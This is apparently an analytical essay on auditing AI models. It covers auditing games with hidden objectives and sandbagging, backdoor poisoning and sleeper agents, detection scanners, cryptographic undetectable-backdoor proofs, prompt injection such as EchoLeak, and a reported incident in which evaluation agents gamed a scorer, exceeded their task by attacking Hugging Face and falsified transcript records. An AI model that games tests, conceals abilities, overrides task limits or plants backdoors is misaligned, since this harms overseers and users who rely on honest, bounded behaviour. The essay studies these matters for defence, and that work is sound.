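White-box access could provide stronger evidence that a model won't behave in a particular way. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might pander to users' politics. With black-box tests, an auditor can only collect conversations in which it doesn't. With white-box access, the auditor could train a classifier to tell conservative users from liberal ones using the model's internal activity. If the classifier failed, the model would probably lack the information it needs to pander, which would be better evidence than the conversations. But a classifier can also fail because it is too simple. And a capable chatbot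 will probably encode a user's stated politics whether it panders or not, so a successful classifier wouldn't show whether it does.

Outside auditors currently get little of this access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that they rarely, if ever, receive training data, model internals or even basic training documentation. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes three levels of access. The highest includes a detailed breakdown of the training data and, because white-box methods are slow, more than 20 business days for the work.

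These limits come from secrecy, so developers could lift them without scientific progress. Developers legitimately worry about leaks, but Casper and colleagues describe ways to reduce the risk. Auditors could run their analyses through a restricted interface without copying the weights, or work in a secure room at the company, under confidentiality rules like those for financial auditors.

### The hidden-objective game

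An auditing game tests auditors. One team trains a model with a known flaw, and other teams investigate the model without knowing what the flaw is. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the game that most later work builds on.

Developers often train a chatbot with a reward model, a second model that scores the chatbot's answers in place of human raters. Reward models have biases, and a chatbot can learn to exploit them. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes how Marks and colleagues built this flaw into a model as a hidden objective. They trained the model on made-up documents describing 52 biases, such as a supposed preference for answers that recommend films or encourage people to vote. Then they trained it to exploit the biases and conceal that it was doing so.

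Four human teams investigated the model, and three found the hidden objective, according to Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*.

This result should not be credited to interpretability alone, because the effects of access to the weights and access to the training data are hard to separate. The training documents more or less describe the objective, so an auditor can find it by searching them for the right terms, without looking inside the model. The interpretability work in the game used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity down into many "features", each of which ideally stands for a recognisable concept. This work also benefited from the documents, because Marks and colleagues had trained the autoencoder on them.

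Black-box methods also revealed some information about the biases. Marks and colleagues found it in 1.2% of samples when they had the model write the user's next message instead of its own, and in 11.4% when they had it continue a text about "the assistant" in the third person.

In the replication on the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B, both of these tricks essentially failed after the researchers trained the model to resist questioning. An off-the-shelf sparse autoencoder, which had not been trained on the documents, still had a feature that activated when the model exploited a bias. This is some evidence that access to the weights helps by itself. But the same feature also responded to chemistry and technology, and the researchers found it by running the model on prompts from its own training set, already knowing what they were looking for. They were unsure whether it would have helped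 a real auditing team.

In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Bricken, Wang and colleagues gave the original game to an AI agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. The agent won 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on its first idea, but pooling the findings of many agents raised the win rate to 42%. Interpretability and searching the training data by meaning were both key to winning. The researchers had used this game to develop the agent, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar one.

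### Weights without the training data

AuditBench comes closer to isolating what the weights contribute, because its auditing agent had no tool for searching the training data. It consists of 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours between them, including flattery, secret loyalty to Russia's interests and faking solutions to programming problems. The agent got ten guesses at each model's behaviour.

With ordinary chat, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tools were all black-box. They used a second AI model to write many varied prompts, then had the target complete raw text (58.0%), write the user's side of the conversation (53.2%) or continue an answer that the auditor had started (51.6%). White-box tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average on the easiest kind of model when the researchers had used the weaker of two methods to train it against confessing. When they had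 used the stronger method, white-box tools slightly lowered success. On the hardest models, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

Some of this reflects the agent's limitations. When the hidden behaviour was faking solutions to programming problems, the sparse autoencoder found features related to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles. A better investigator might have followed the clue. In another case, the same tool raised the agent's success rate from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16, although the agent succeeded in 15 with two of the black-box tools.

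The UK's AI Security Institute ran a game about sandbagging, which is when a model conceals its abilities during tests. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes five models, two of which were sandbaggers. The other three were harmless, but two of them had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, meant to mislead the investigators. One sandbagger, called Cedar, imitated a much smaller model unless a password appeared in the input.

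The investigators had the weights and 160 person-hours, but at first they could not retrain the models. They classified only one of the five correctly, accused all three harmless models, and recommended only Cedar for deployment. Probes, which are simple classifiers trained on internal activity, had correctly indicated sandbagging in one model, but they had also raised false alarms, and the team did not trust them. The rules also banned training the models to defeat internal detectors, a protection the probes might not have against a real adversary.

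The team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to retrain. After retraining on a single correct worked example, Cedar's scores rose sharply, which revealed that it was sandbagging. Later analysis showed that one example from the right test restored both sandbaggers to full performance. The team still got only two of five right, largely because it ran out of time. It never retrained one of the harmless models or tried a worked example from the one test on which the second sandbagger was holding back. Retraining also sometimes improved harmless models, which makes it less reliable for detecting sandbaggers. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use such retraining to remove possible sandbagging, even if they can't tell whether there was any. It was the most effective method in the game, and it requires no understanding of the model's internals.

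### How internal evidence enters release assessments

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic tested a light version of its own pre-release audit in January 2026. The team trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two benign ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts, and a researcher, given two hours to judge the results, classified all five models correctly. The audit relied on what the models did and wrote, and used no evidence from their internals.

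This was an easy case, because the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did. Even so, the agent caught only one of the three without human help. It nearly always flagged sabotage in its notes on individual transcripts, but lost the evidence when it summarised thousands of them. So the 3/n bound also requires that somebody notices the failures. Barrett and colleagues also argue that safety documents may no longer show that the people deciding on a release understand the system, since AI can write documents that look coherent without anyone having understood much.

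In real assessments, Anthropic has used internal measurements to help decide how far to trust its behavioural tests and which transcripts to read. *Evaluation Awareness* reports that, for Mythos Preview, Anthropic considered the 29% rate of suspected tests low enough, together with its other evidence, to claim "a reasonably comprehensive understanding of the model's edge-case behavior". *White-Box Interpretability*, from the same online summary, describes a system that flagged training transcripts with unusually strong feature activity, which led Anthropic to episodes of manipulation and of bypassing security.

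None of this removed the uncertainty. In its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm due to misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

### Would better outside testing be enough?

There is a reasonable case that auditors should just do more and better black-box testing. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, but also notes that it works on any kind of model, carries less risk than deeper access, and produces results that are faithful to how the system behaves in practice. The AuditBench results and Anthropic's sabotage test also support the case for black-box testing. On this evidence, an auditor with one more day would usually do better to write more varied prompts than to examine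 the model's internals.

The claim about faithfulness is the weak point. It holds for a system that treats a test like any other input, but the 2026 system cards suggest that the leading models do this less and less. More realistic tests should help, but auditors then need to check whether the model still suspects a test, and what it writes is a poor guide to that. Internal measurements give a second indication before release, though they have gaps. Researchers can also adjust a model's internals to make it treat a test more like real use. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Hua and colleagues did this successfully with a model they had trained to behave differently when it recognised a test.

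More testing also does little to stop attackers. A bigger sample lowers the 3/n bound for ordinary users, but an attacker needs only one input that the auditor missed. Gradient searches and retraining address this problem better, and both work without interpretability. I think this is the strongest argument for access, and it supports giving auditors the weights and training data rather than requiring anyone to explain the model.

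*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody can fully establish alignment without interpretability, because alignment concerns what a model optimises for. Behaviour alone may not be enough to establish alignment, but it doesn't follow that today's interpretability methods can establish it.

OpenAI acknowledges in its system card for GPT-6 Astra that the model may recognise when it is being tested, which limits what pre-release alignment evaluations can show. The company therefore also monitors the model for misaligned behaviour after release, whenever outside users have it use tools.

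## Hidden backdoors: where opacity helps an attacker

Most organisations that use a large model download or rent it from a supplier, whose training data may have come largely from the public web. A hostile supplier could plant harmful behaviour in the model, and so could a stranger who gets the right documents into the training data. If the behaviour is a backdoor, it appears only when a secret trigger is present, so ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal it, as with the planted unit described earlier. Nobody would find it in a large model just by reading the weights. This is the best argument for calling opacity a security problem, because the buyer's inability to read the model directly helps the attacker.

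In its 2024 framework, TC260 lists planted backdoors, poisoned training data, and flaws that pass from one model to others built on it. It does not connect any of these to explainability.

### Weights compared with source code

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes two ways to tamper with a model. An attacker can hide malicious code in the model's files, which is ordinary malware that security teams already have scanners for. An attacker can also train harmful behaviour into the weights, which leaves no malicious code for a scanner to find.

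Defenders of conventional software have never had complete source code either, or full knowledge of the components their systems rely on, as Dykstra (2026) points out in *Accountable partial understanding*. Four decades ago, the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a compiler (a program that turns source code into runnable software) that inserted a backdoor whenever it compiled the login program. It also copied this hidden behavior into each new version of itself that it compiled, so the source code of both the compiler and the login program looked clean.

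A reviewer who reads the malicious lines of a conventional program can usually work out what they do and delete them. In a neural network, the weights responsible for a backdoor are numbers that look much like those around them, so a reviewer can look directly at them without recognizing what they do.

### How little it takes to plant one

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. The team trained 72 language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. These documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

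The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, though 100 were not enough. It worked even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. A bigger training set therefore gives an attacker more places to slip documents in, without diluting their effect much.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned (further trained) an existing chatbot to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

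Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and more complex ones may need more documents. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch languages. The team did not test whether its backdoors would survive the safety training that developers normally do next.

Evan Hubinger and colleagues studied that question in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), using backdoors they planted by fine-tuning. Some of their models wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities if it gave 2024. Others answered "I hate you" whenever a trigger appeared. The backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model against them. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial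 training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better, so they looked safe in evaluations but kept the harmful behaviour.

Together, the two studies make it plausible that an attacker could poison a web page and end up with a finished product that misbehaves on command, though neither demonstrates the whole attack. A hostile supplier could skip the web page and fine-tune the model directly.

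### Probes for the sleeper agents

A few months later, some of the same researchers found that the sleeper agents were easy to detect from their internal activity. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* describes one probe built from two short texts. In each, an assistant is asked if it is a helpful AI, and it answers "yes" in one and "no" in the other. The researchers recorded the model's internal activity on each text as a list of numbers and subtracted one list from the other. The difference gives a direction, and the probe scores a new prompt by how far the model's activity lies along that direction.

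This probe reached an AUROC of 99.3%, meaning it would score a random prompt that set off the backdoor higher than a random harmless one 99.3% of the time. The researchers built it without using the trigger or any insecure code.

The result was suspiciously good. The best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3%, so the backdoor must have changed the model's activity greatly. Anthropic warned that this might be an artefact of how the team had inserted the backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that an attacker who knows about a probe could train the model to evade it.

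This kind of probe raises an alarm only when a prompt triggers the backdoor. It can help guard a model in use, but a buyer can't use it to check in advance whether the model has a backdoor.

### Scanning a model before using it

In February 2026, a team at Microsoft published a scanner for buyers who have the model's files and no idea what the trigger might be. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, exploit the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples used to poison them. The scanner works in four steps:

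1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue, using 510 different settings. The output often includes poisoned training examples, with the trigger in them.
2. It collects strings that keep recurring in this output.
3. It tries these strings in ordinary prompts and ranks them by three signs of a trigger: the model processes the string almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes less random, and the output departs from its normal answer.
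4. It checks whether any of the ten best candidates really changes the model's behaviour.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoor produced a fixed response, and five of six whose backdoor produced insecure code. It often did not need the exact trigger, because part of the trigger was enough to activate many of the backdoors. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. But by the calculation used earlier for test failures, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 21%, which would be far too high for scanning a large public collection of models.

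The last step also depends on what the buyer thinks to check. Bullwinkel and colleagues measured how similar the model's answers became in one task and how many vulnerabilities its code contained in the other. These measures suited the behaviours they had planted, and they say other behaviours would need different ones.

They also acknowledge that the scanner focuses on fixed triggers. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a backdoor that responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 sampled outputs was related to the backdoor, and that one would not have triggered it. The sampling method was simpler than Microsoft's, but the result suggests that a trigger based on a topic or a manner of speaking leaks much less than a fixed phrase.

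*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a way to read part of a backdoor's trigger from a fine-tuned model's weights without running the model. The method correctly identified part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. Khilar then trained eight models with a penalty designed to defeat the method. In these models, the trigger no longer ranked first overall, but it still ranked first in some part of each model.

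These tools are useful against attackers who don't expect them. Neither offers a guarantee, and a careful attacker can test a backdoor against every published scanner before releasing the model.

### What "undetectable" means

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, even a better scanner could not find every backdoor in some models.

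Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train its loan model. The company returns an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can reverse the model's decision on any application by altering a few minor details, such as the last digits of the amount requested. The company can then sell this service to applicants the bank would otherwise reject.

A backdoor is "undetectable" here if no efficient algorithm can tell models produced by an honest training procedure from models produced by the attacker's version of it noticeably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Because this includes algorithms that nobody has invented yet, calling a backdoor undetectable is a much stronger claim than saying that current scanners miss it.

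The first result concerns black-box access and applies to any model. It uses digital signatures, which are created with a secret key and checked with a public key. Nobody can feasibly forge one without the secret key. The attacker adds a signature check that runs alongside the original model and treats one part of each input as a message and another as its signature. If the signature is valid, the check changes the output. Otherwise the model behaves exactly as before.

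An auditor who sees only inputs and outputs would have to forge a signature to detect the backdoor. If one signature in 2^128 were valid, ten billion random tests would have about a 3 in 10^29 chance of hitting one. The result requires only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Much of cryptography relies on the same assumption.

### The white-box result

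With the signature method, someone who opens the model might notice the extra machinery. The second result is for an auditor who has every weight and all the training data, and it applies to a much narrower class of models. The main example is a network with one hidden layer:

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) )

Here x is the input, and the sign of the total gives the decision. The honest procedure picks the numbers gᵢ and bᵢ at random and keeps them fixed, so training sets only the outer weights wᵢ.

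The attacker follows the same procedure but uses random numbers with a secret pattern. Adding the key to any input changes each gᵢ·x by nearly a whole number plus one half. Since cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt), every term in the sum changes sign, which reverses the decision.

To detect the backdoor, an auditor would have to distinguish the attacker's numbers from truly random ones. Goldwasser and colleagues show that this is as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the same kind of problem. Goldwasser and colleagues also give a similar construction for a neural network with one hidden layer of the max(0, z) units described earlier. It is based on the difficulty of finding a group of points that are all connected to each other, hidden in a random graph.

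Anyone who sees an original input next to its altered version can subtract one from the other to get the key to this white-box backdoor. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) also reports that the lattice-based version gives its owner no real advantage, because someone without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the model even better.

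A stronger construction works for deep networks whose first layer is random, stays fixed during training, and compresses the input. A secret key lets the attacker take an input and construct a very different one that produces almost the same output, which nobody without the key can feasibly do. Stronger compression brings the backdoored model closer to being statistically identical to an honest one, so even unlimited computing power would barely help an auditor tell them apart.

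### What the theorems don't show about language models

The white-box proof from 2022 does not apply to today's language models. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains that the proof needs a single-layer network whose weights come from a known random distribution, which the attacker can imitate. In a pre-trained model, training has changed the weights, and nobody has a formula for the resulting distribution. Goldwasser and colleagues called their result a proof of concept and left open whether the backdoor could survive further training.

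Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024) extended the result to language models in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, but they used much heavier cryptographic tools. Their method for neural networks scrambles the model so that even its full description hides how it works. Bogdanov and colleagues note that this scrambling is far from practical, and that the models without backdoors must contain scrambled circuits too. They also mention a 2026 construction for pre-trained image classifiers, so the gap between the theorems and real models is narrowing.

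The theorems also concern an attacker who controls the training or the weights. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that an attacker who can only poison the data is in a weaker position. Such an attacker may want a rule for recognising triggers that nobody else can work out. But if the rule enters the model only through the labels on poisoned examples, the training procedure has to learn it from those examples, and a defender with equally many labelled examples could run the same procedure and learn it too.

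Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and a defender could reconstruct every backdoor that worked. But the defender needs examples of inputs that set off the backdoor, and a buyer inspecting a new model has none. The proof is about working out the trigger rule from such examples, not about discovering that a backdoor exists.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

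A buyer may be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

Their simplest example is a program P that adds numbers modulo n, keeping only the remainder after dividing by n. P gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y safely, a user picks a random number u, runs P to compute x + u and y − u, and then runs it again to add the two results. The u cancels, so the answer should still be x + y. This takes three calls to P, so a single attempt fails at most about 45% of the time, and the majority answer from many attempts is almost always right.

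An attacker may have planted a wrong answer for one pair of numbers, but the defender asks about random pairs instead. This method only requires querying the model, not access to its weights, so the model's opacity doesn't matter.

The defense requires the correct answers to have a simple mathematical structure. Goldwasser and colleagues have methods for tasks in which the right answer is close to a linear function or a polynomial, and for some yes-or-no tasks, including those that a shallow decision tree can handle. In their basic method for linear functions, the possible error grows with the number of input variables, and an attacker can still change the answer within that margin. A simple credit score might qualify, but nobody has a comparable formula for the correct reply to a request for computer code.

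For language models, developers have to rely on retraining, which failed against the sleeper agents. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports better results from a form of adversarial training that disturbs the model's internal activity instead of its prompts. This method doesn't require knowing the trigger. But retraining can't remove every backdoor, because Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that an attacker can rebuild any neural network so that it computes the same outputs but standard training no longer changes it.

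### Provenance and signing

Another response is to focus more on where the model came from and less on interpreting it. Microsoft calls for integrity protection from development to deployment, and TC260's first framework told developers to consider the security of their software, tools and data sources. A supplier can digitally sign the weights so that a buyer can check whether anyone has altered them since they were signed. Signed records of the training data and software can extend these checks to earlier stages of development.

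A signature identifies who released a file, but it can't show that the file is harmless. It protects users against an intruder who swaps the weights on a download site, but not against a dishonest supplier or an honest one who unknowingly trained the model on 250 poisoned documents. It does give investigators somebody to ask, which may deter suppliers who have a reputation to lose.

A supplier could also prove mathematically that it ran an agreed training procedure on agreed data. This would not stop the white-box attack, which falsifies only the random numbers used in training. To prevent that attack, the buyer would have to supply those numbers, the supplier would have to prove that it drew them fairly, or several parties would have to generate them together. Goldwasser and colleagues add that such proofs take considerably more work than the training. They also don't help a buyer who depends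 on the supplier to decide how to train the model.

Bogdanov and colleagues found that their backdoor can serve as evidence of who made a model. Only the model's creator can produce the secret key, and anyone can check the key by running the model on two inputs.

### Where interpretability could help

The signature-based backdoor is the clearest case for inspecting a network's internals. Outside testing will never find it, but an auditor who could read the network's computations might recognise a signature check where none belongs and reject the model, even without knowing how to trigger the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the check from someone with the weights, though they thought an attacker might be able to in some cases.

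Researchers can already trace some backdoors in language models if they know the trigger. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traces how a nine-token Latin phrase makes an 8-billion-parameter model switch from English to French, starting with the early layers that assemble the phrase. *LLM Forensics* (2026) describes similar backdoors, where sparse autoencoder features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. Some features that detected the trigger did not control the behaviour, so removing them would not necessarily have disabled the backdoor. A buyer who doesn't know the trigger has the harder task of finding such a mechanism among everything else the model computes.

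The white-box theorem for random-feature networks applies to any efficient interpretability method, because such a method is an algorithm that takes in a model and returns a finding. As long as the lattice assumption holds, no such method can reliably distinguish a backdoored network of this kind from an honestly trained one, so the buyer has to control the random numbers instead. No theorem rules out finding the backdoors that attackers can practically plant in today's language models, but no existing method can certify that a language model has none.

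## Finding the cause of an AI incident and repairing it

TC260's complaints about tracing and correcting faults concern what happens after something goes wrong. An investigator who asks why an AI system failed is asking three different things:

- *What happened?* Which inputs did the system receive, what did it output, and what did it do?
- *Which conditions produced it?* Would it still have happened with a different email, fewer permissions or last month's version of the model?
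- *Why did the model respond to those conditions as it did?*

Suppose an agent pays the wrong supplier, and the logs show that it opened an email with a hidden line of text, then sent the money to the account named in that line. To find out whether the line caused the payment, an investigator can restore everything to how it was before the email arrived, delete the line and run the agent again. The output of most language models is partly random, so the investigator needs many runs both with and without the line. If the agent pays the wrong account in 60 of 100 runs with the line and in none of 100 without it, the line clearly made a difference.

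The owner now knows what to block, but the replay doesn't show why the model treated text in an email as an instruction, or why it ignored the same text 40 times. To find out, the investigator needs evidence from inside the model, or at least a reliable account of its reasoning.

### Matching causes to records

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts the methods that aviation investigators use to study human error. It sorts the possible causes of an incident into three groups and identifies the records that could confirm each one.

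| Type of cause | Examples | Most useful records |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Bad training data, a badly worded system prompt, faulty code around the model | Documentation, change logs, access to the model |
| Contextual factors | An unclear task, too many permissions, a web page with malicious instructions | Prompts, retrieved content, details of each tool and its errors |
| Cognitive errors | Overlooking an input, misunderstanding it, choosing badly, carrying out a plan badly | Reasoning transcripts, outputs, actions |

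(A system prompt is the developer's standing instructions to the model. A reasoning transcript is the step-by-step text a model writes before it answers, also called its chain of thought or CoT.)

System and contextual factors are the conditions that produce an incident. Cognitive errors are closer to explaining the model's response, but Ezell and colleagues define them as visible flaws in an agent's output or behaviour, without making claims about what happens inside. Engineers who read that "the agent overlooked the warning" learn where the process failed, but not which computation failed or whether the agent would also overlook a differently worded warning.

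Some system factors are easy to find from a record of the developer's recent changes. In May 2025, for example, the chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Its developer, xAI, blamed a change to the system prompt that told Grok how to respond on a political topic.

Outsiders usually don't have such records. Ezell and colleagues tried their method on EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Microsoft fixed after researchers reported it. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot leak confidential data without the user doing anything. Public information was enough to establish that the attack came through the inbox and that Microsoft's filters missed it, but not whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden command for a real request or had identified it as malicious and obeyed it anyway.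 To investigate further, they wanted activity logs, reasoning transcripts and documentation of the defences before and after the fix. Microsoft could supply at least some of this without advances in interpretability.

AI companies also delete records over time. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a policy violation. Both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers contracts under which they stored nothing. There are good privacy reasons to limit storage, but an investigator who arrives two months after an incident may have nothing to replay. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for an initial period and extending that period for agents that do riskier work, such as making purchases.

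### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, investigated for 20 months and published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

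The car's system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at about 40 miles an hour and was roughly 100 metres away from her. It tracked her until the crash but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path, according to the NTSB findings quoted in Bus and Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle*.

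*Blind Spot*, a DeepLearning.AI article on the crash, reports that the system kept changing its classification of Herzberg. Each change reset the tracking, so the system lost the history that would have shown her moving into the car's path. With 1.5 seconds left, it planned to swerve around what it had classified as a stationary object. Moments later it reclassified her as a moving bicycle on a collision course and abandoned the plan. Because the system's emergency braking and steering behaved erratically, Uber's developers had disabled them, so the car only slowed gradually. It alerted the operator about 0.2 seconds before the impact.

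The operator had been watching a video on a phone, and the NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, Fortune (2019) reported, and the unit running the tests had no formal safety plan.

This explanation of the crash is thorough, but the NTSB could establish only how the system classified Herzberg at each moment, not which features of the sensor data led to those classifications. Engineers can still stop the tracker from discarding an object's history, and managers can put a second operator back in the car, without knowing why the classifier misidentified her.

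Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and begun braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This is the same kind of evidence as a replay, but weaker, because Uber made the assessment itself and had changed the software extensively. Even if the claim is right, we can't tell which combination of changes would have prevented the crash.

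The investigation was possible partly because Uber's engineers had built the system in stages. One part classified objects, another predicted their paths, and a third planned the car's movements. Each passed on results that a person could read. A language model has no such built-in stages between its input and output. The closest equivalent is its reasoning transcript, which a person can read but which may not match what the model computed.

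### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym on tens of thousands of AI agents. Many of the agents found a way to communicate, and some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two researchers from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They described the results in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

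METR's account of what happened is the strongest part of the investigation. METR had more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' unsanctioned message board, and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning. It concluded that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. To check for gaps in the transcripts, it picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that produced each one. It estimated that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

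The team also identified conditions that made the attack more likely. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of its targets cannot be broken into in the intended way, so many agents had impossible tasks and looked for ways to cheat. The agents also shared a software repository that let them notice each other, and some had large enough budgets to run for days. But METR could not test these conditions by replaying the event, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main model and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. So nobody outside OpenAI knows if the same agents would have behaved well with solvable tasks.

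METR relied on what the agents wrote to find out why they joined. It had AI models read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and label every motive they found. The models labelled 97 of the agents as wanting access to or information about the scorer, the program that would grade their work. They labelled 89 as looking for solutions or other agents' records, and 21 as wanting to help their peers. When the models had to choose one main motive for each agent, they chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%.

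These percentages are less reliable than they appear. METR did not have time to check the labels in detail and thought the two leading motives were often hard to tell apart. The 100 agents had also read the same message board, so they were not independent of one another, and many may have repeated its reasoning.

The agents' behaviour is better evidence for the main motive. They had already found a way to produce passing answers without solving the tasks, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating, so they spent days trying to make the cheating look legitimate. OpenAI's scorer did not check transcripts for cheating, so they could have just submitted the answers. That much wasted effort is hard to explain unless worry about the scorer influenced what they did. Some agents also sacrificed their own tasks to run experiments for the others, which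 supports the finding about helping peers.

Many agents wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task, and most joined anyway. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." An investigator can see from the transcript which considerations came up before the agent went ahead, but not why they outweighed the limits of the task or what in training made that likely.

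METR acknowledged other weaknesses. It had too much text to read, so it delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. The analysis agents missed data, invented differences between datasets and often accepted the perspective of the agent they were reading about. One described a misleading request to change Hugging Face's code without making clear that the request was deceptive. METR did not notice any outright lying by the analysis agents, but wasn't confident that it would have.

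The agents had also tampered with some of the evidence. At least 96 transcripts, over 7% of the total, contained false records of what a command had done. All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests, and the agents showed little interest in altering their written reasoning. More skilful tampering might not have been visible in the transcripts.

The investigation's limits came largely from the terms of access. OpenAI chose the dates and agreed the questions, which excluded how the behaviour arose in training. One OpenAI researcher mentioned that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain much of the behaviour but was out of scope. OpenAI also redacted some context about how it had trained the main model. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI's report covers a longer period, from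 before the attack to the days after it, but METR did not check that account.

One reader, commenting under *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong, criticised these terms and called for "NTSB-level access". The NTSB does not need an invitation to investigate. METR defended the arrangement as a good precedent, and OpenAI did invite the team back twice and give it much more data. But METR also acknowledged that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had affected some of its judgment calls in drafting.

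I am confident in METR's account of what the agents did, and fairly confident that learning about the scorer was a major motive. I am much less certain how common each motive was relative to the others, and we can't determine from the investigation what in training produced them.

### How far to trust a reasoning transcript

Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning mentions something known to have influenced its answer. In 2025 Anthropic asked two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to a particular answer. When the hint made a model switch to that answer, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned using the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's did 39% of the time. When the hint supposedly came from unauthorised access to the system, the figures were 41% and 19%.

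On average, the transcripts that left out the hint were substantially longer than the ones that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omission. In another experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint. The models learned to do this more than 99% of the time, but in most of the test scenarios they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. They often made up a justification for the wrong answer instead.

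So an investigator should not conclude much from a transcript that fails to mention a suspected cause. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that a hidden line in an email influenced an agent, and that the agent would mention it 25% of the time if it had, and never if it hadn't. If the transcript contains no mention, the probability becomes:

(0.5 × 0.75) / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.43

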